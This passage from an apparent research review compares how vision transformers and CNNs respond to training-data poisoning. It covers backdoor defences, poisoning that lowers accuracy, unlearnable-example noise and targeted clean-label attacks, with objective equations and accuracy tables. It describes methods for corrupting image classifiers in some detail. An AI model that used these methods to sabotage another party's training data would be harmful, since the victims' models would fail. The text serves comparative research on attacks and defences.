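Poor settings could account for some of the remaining gap. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that many defences on PreAct-ResNet18 depended heavily on a few settings, especially how much to prune. They suggest that fine-tuning could also fail when the model already fitted the clean images so well that it had few errors to correct, so its weights hardly changed. Against one clean-label attack, fine-tuning worked much better when 10% of the training data was poisoned than when 5% was. Before the defence, the model with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the model with 10%.

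A pre-trained ViT may fit the clean images just as closely, so the same brief fine-tuning could leave its backdoor in place. The optimiser may matter too, because several ViTs in earlier comparisons trained badly with the SGD settings that suit ResNets. Nobody appears to have published a test of BackdoorBench's defences retuned for ViT-B/16, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain after retuning.

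At least one recent defence works on both ViTs and CNNs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that its decoy-shortcut method, which nearly eliminated BadNets in three ViTs, was also best or second-best in most tests on three small CNNs. The ViT test may have been easier, though, because the attacker fine-tuned a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data. The paper notes that what such a model has learned about ordinary images is separate from the backdoor from the start.

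## Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can also poison training data to make a model fail on ordinary images with no trigger. Availability poisoning lowers overall accuracy, usually by adding a limited number of bad images. With unlearnable examples, every training image carries faint noise, so that a model trained on them learns almost nothing useful. Privacy researchers propose using them to stop companies from training on people's photographs. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test image.

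There is much less evidence about how transformers respond to poisoning without a trigger than about how they respond to backdoors. Several groups set out to compare backdoored transformers with CNNs, but most studies of poisoning without a trigger include a transformer only as an extra test, usually on the small images of CIFAR-10. None of the results below are for DeiT.

### Adding bad images

To lower accuracy with a few added images, the attacker has to predict what training will do with them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, simplify the problem by attacking a frozen network with only a linear classifier left to train. Their Gradient Canceling attack starts by choosing classifier weights $\hat\omega$ that perform badly. It then looks for poisoned images $D_p$ that, together with the clean images $D$, satisfy

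$$\nabla_\omega L(D;\hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega L(D_p;\hat\omega) = 0$$

The two gradients cancel, so training that starts at $\hat\omega$ stays there. A linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex, so training from any other starting point should lead to an equally bad solution.

Lu and colleagues ran the attack on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, both pre-trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3 and then used to classify CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 93.0% for ResNet-50 and 98.9% for ViT-B. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points. The budget is the number of poisoned images as a share of the 50,000 clean ones:

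| Limits on the poisoned images | Network | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| None | ViT-B | 40.1 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| Normal pixel range, close to real images | ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Normal pixel range, close to real images | ViT-B | 4.3 | 6.0 | 13.1 | 17.7 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B lost almost the same amount of accuracy at every budget. Without limits, 1,500 poisoned images were enough to ruin either classifier, but those for ResNet-50 had values about 290 times larger than normal, which a simple check would catch. A stronger attack first computes harmful features and then looks for images that produce them. At a 3% budget, after images with abnormal values were removed, this attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.2 points and ViT-B's by 6.3.

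This comparison is the closest to a matched one, because both networks had the same kind of pre-training. But the frozen layers were not trained on the poisoned images, so the experiment can't show whether attention and convolution learn differently from them.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, attacked the training of whole networks. Their attacker is far more powerful than someone who uploads a few pictures, because it knows the current weights and adds newly computed images at every training step. It picks a gradient that would damage the model, then searches for images whose own gradient comes close to it. In the most effective version against the CNN, the harmful gradient is

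$$g^{\text{atk}} = g - z\,\sigma$$

where $g$ is the average gradient on clean images the attacker holds, σ the spread of each entry across those images, and $z$ a factor chosen to do the most harm. The match is only approximate, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the small CNN in the test has 1.6 million weights.

With SGD, poisoning 1% of each batch made training diverge in three of four runs on this CNN. Bouaziz and colleagues report "far less success" on a tiny ViT with 8-by-8-pixel input patches, which needed more poison, though two of the three attacks did reduce it to chance level at high enough rates. The optimiser could explain the ViT's apparent resistance, because the ViT was trained with Adam, which rescales each update, and Adam also protected the CNN. With 20% poison, the CNN's best validation accuracy under Adam was still between 61% and 63%, compared with 67% without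 an attack.

### Noise on every image

Unlearnable examples rely on a shortcut. The original method, error-minimising noise, trains a network and the noise together so that both lower the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

This is adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. Once the network can predict the label from the noise alone, the loss and its gradients are close to zero, so the network learns little about what the objects look like. Clean test images lack the noise, so the network's predictions on them are little better than chance. Other methods use ordinary adversarial examples as training images, or add patterns computed without a trained network.

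The source network is usually a CNN, which could make the noise less effective on transformers. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained several architectures on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. These are the accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, where guessing would give 10%. LeNet-5 is a small CNN from the 1990s, and the last column is a fully connected network with three layers:

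| Noise | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | LeNet-5 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 80.7 | 62.1 |
| Error-minimising (EM) | 24.2 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial (AP) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 61.0 |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 23.1 | 19.0 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 |
| Autoregressive (AR) | 17.4 | 15.3 | 24.2 | 73.3 | 62.0 |
| Robust error-minimising (REM) | 22.9 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
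| Stable error-minimising (SEM) | 14.8 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 22.9 | 54.4 |
| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 12.0 | 13.0 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Transferable (TUE) | 11.3 | 10.0 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 56.6 |
| Mutual-information (MI-UE) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 14.2 |

ViT-B was more accurate than ResNet-18 on eight of the nine datasets, and its accuracy was about ten points higher on average over all nine. It still lost at least half of its clean accuracy on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues' own method, MI-UE, which makes the features of all images in a class nearly identical, left ViT-B only a few points above chance.

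A mismatch between a CNN source and a transformer target can't explain all of this. ViT-B did best against NTGA, which uses fully connected networks as its source. Autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule determines each pixel value from its neighbours, was designed to fool convolutional networks. It worked nearly as well on ViT-B as on the ResNets but barely affected the convolutional LeNet-5. Zhu and colleagues find that shallow networks are generally less affected, so depth may matter as much as the type of layer.

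### Is attention responsible?

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested a wider range of architectures, including Swin. They too used ResNet-18 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the dataset. PUE is another earlier method, and FUSE is their own:

| Noise | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | ConvNeXt | MLP-Mixer | ViT | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 17.9 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| TUE | 13.4 | 26.3 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
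| GUE | 13.0 | 13.7 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| PUE | 12.6 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 20.1 | 34.2 |
| FUSE | 11.4 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 15.5 |

Swin-T classified almost half of the test images correctly under TUE, far more than any other network. But attention isn't necessary for resistance, since VGG-11, a plain CNN, did at least as well as ViT on every dataset except GUE. On GUE, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt did best, and they have no attention either. The results also don't fit the claim in *DiffUE* (2026) that such noise weakens the more the target network differs from the one used to make it. EM noise made on a ResNet reduced the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, which isn't a conventional CNN, almost to chance, while VGG-11 kept 29.3%. *DiffUE* tested transfer only among CNNs.

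Generating the noise on a ViT tests transfer more directly. When Cai and colleagues did this with TUE, ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.3%, compared with 26.3% when the noise was generated on ResNet-18. EM noise was no more effective when generated on ViT, leaving accuracy at 29.7%, compared with 24.4% for noise from ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, TUE noise generated on the same architecture as the target lowered ViT's accuracy from 42.1% to 24.0% and ResNet-18's from 76.3% to 1.2%. The choice of source therefore explains only part of ViT's resistance.

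Another possible explanation is the frequency of the noise. Cai and colleagues found that most existing noise depends on fine detail. When they removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet-18's accuracy under matched TUE rose from 10.0% to 52.2%, and ViT's from 15.3% to 60.6%. In earlier experiments with adversarial examples, ViTs were less sensitive to fine-grained changes than CNNs, so they might also be slower to learn a shortcut made of such changes. Consistent with this explanation, FUSE, which spreads its noise over all frequencies, left ViT at chance level. But FUSE was also the most effective noise on most CNNs, so it may just be stronger.

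The speed at which a network learns poisoned data matters because a victim can stop training early. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial noise ended at 8.2% accuracy but had reached 57.3% around the eighth epoch. A victim with some clean validation images could have kept that earlier version. This defence was less effective against noise that the network learned quickly. They designed some of their noise around CNNs' preference for local patterns, and blocks of uniform colour, four to an image, limited peak accuracy to 24.5%. They tested no transformers. A ViT might learn such patterns at a different speed, in which case comparing only final accuracies could be misleading.

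A network with low final accuracy can also still have learned something. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) retrained the last layer of poisoned networks on 5,000 clean images. A ViT poisoned with error-minimising noise then reached 49.6% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for a ViT whose other layers were random. For VGG-16 the gain was only 2.2 points, and GoogLeNet did seven points worse than its random counterpart. The ViT had the largest gain on every unlearnable dataset in the study.

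### Augmentation and pre-training

Zhu and colleagues used the same random crops and flips for all networks on CIFAR-10, so DeiT's heavy augmentation can't be what helped their ViT-B. Stronger augmentation did little for ResNet-18, whose accuracy under EM noise was 24.1% with CutMix, practically unchanged, and 27.2% with Mixup. Cai and colleagues found somewhat larger gains, from 10.2% to 26.2% with CutMix and 32.8% with Mixup. Against another kind of noise, OPS, CutMix raised accuracy from 15.6% to 76.4%. Augmentation can therefore help a lot against particular kinds of noise, but no one appears to have trained a ViT and a CNN with DeiT's full recipe on the same unlearnable data.

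Adversarial training works much better. At 8/255, it restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 84.6% under EM noise, close to the 85.1% the model reached when adversarially trained on clean data.

Pre-training also has a large effect, including in CNNs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. Under TUE it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean data, whereas a ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 10.7%. Under EM noise, accuracy was 61.8% with pre-training and 16.4% without. As the researchers replaced more of the pre-trained layers with randomly initialised ones, the protection gradually returned. A pre-trained network can already recognise objects, so it can learn the task without the shortcut.

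Li and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and Tiny-ViT models, and describe them as more resilient than CNNs. They attribute this to richer pre-training. One of their examples is an accuracy of over 90% under TUE on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because the four CNNs in their main test reached only 84% to 88% on clean data and lost less than two points to TUE, so the transformers may mostly have been better classifiers to begin with.

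Pre-training might even have influenced the main comparison. Zhu and colleagues' ViT-B reached 90.9% on clean CIFAR-10, while Cai and colleagues' ViT reached 72.3%. Accuracy above 90% is unusually high for a ViT trained from random weights with only crops and flips as augmentation. If that ViT-B started from pre-trained weights, some of its ten-point lead over ResNet-18 would be due to pre-training rather than attention.

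How much pre-training helps depends on which weights the victim updates. In Lu and colleagues' tests of EM noise, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch fell to 18.9% accuracy. A pre-trained one fell to 66.1% when all its weights were updated, but only to 85.2% when just the classifier was. The training objective matters too. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which introduced TUE, found that EM noise lowered a supervised model's accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% but lowered a self-supervised model's by only 0.2%, because self-supervised training doesn't use the labels that the noise is correlated with.

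Attackers can design noise for pre-trained networks. Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, gives each class its own noise pattern. It lets a pre-trained source network learn the correct labels with the matching noise, then adjusts the patterns to override what the image shows:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^j),\, y^j\big) \quad \text{for } i \ne j$$

Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, and $\delta^j$ and $y^j$ are the noise and label of class $j$. The model should therefore classify a picture of a frog with the noise for ships as a ship. BAIT lowered the accuracy of the pre-trained ResNet-18 to 14.4%, and noise made on a ResNet-18 also outperformed the earlier methods on the three pre-trained transformers.

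### Changing the label of one image

In targeted clean-label poisoning, the attacker wants the model to assign one test image $t$ to a particular wrong class. Feature collision, a 2018 method that Lu and colleagues adapted for their stronger attack, makes its poisoned images in much the same way as the hidden-trigger backdoor. It alters a training image from that wrong class so that its features nearly match those of $t$, while its appearance and correct label stay the same. A classifier that learns this label is then likely to assign it to $t$ as well. If the victim trains the whole network, the features change and the two images' features may no longer match. Later attacks instead make the poisoned images produce the gradient that would train the network to misclassify $t$.

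No published study appears to compare how well either method works on a CNN and on a ViT, DeiT or Swin. The closest evidence comes from the hidden-trigger backdoor, which succeeded more often on ViT-Base than on ResNet50. A pre-trained ViT's features can therefore be imitated in this way. But Subramanya and colleagues measured success across a whole class of triggered images, so their result is weak evidence of how often an attacker could get one chosen, unaltered image misclassified.
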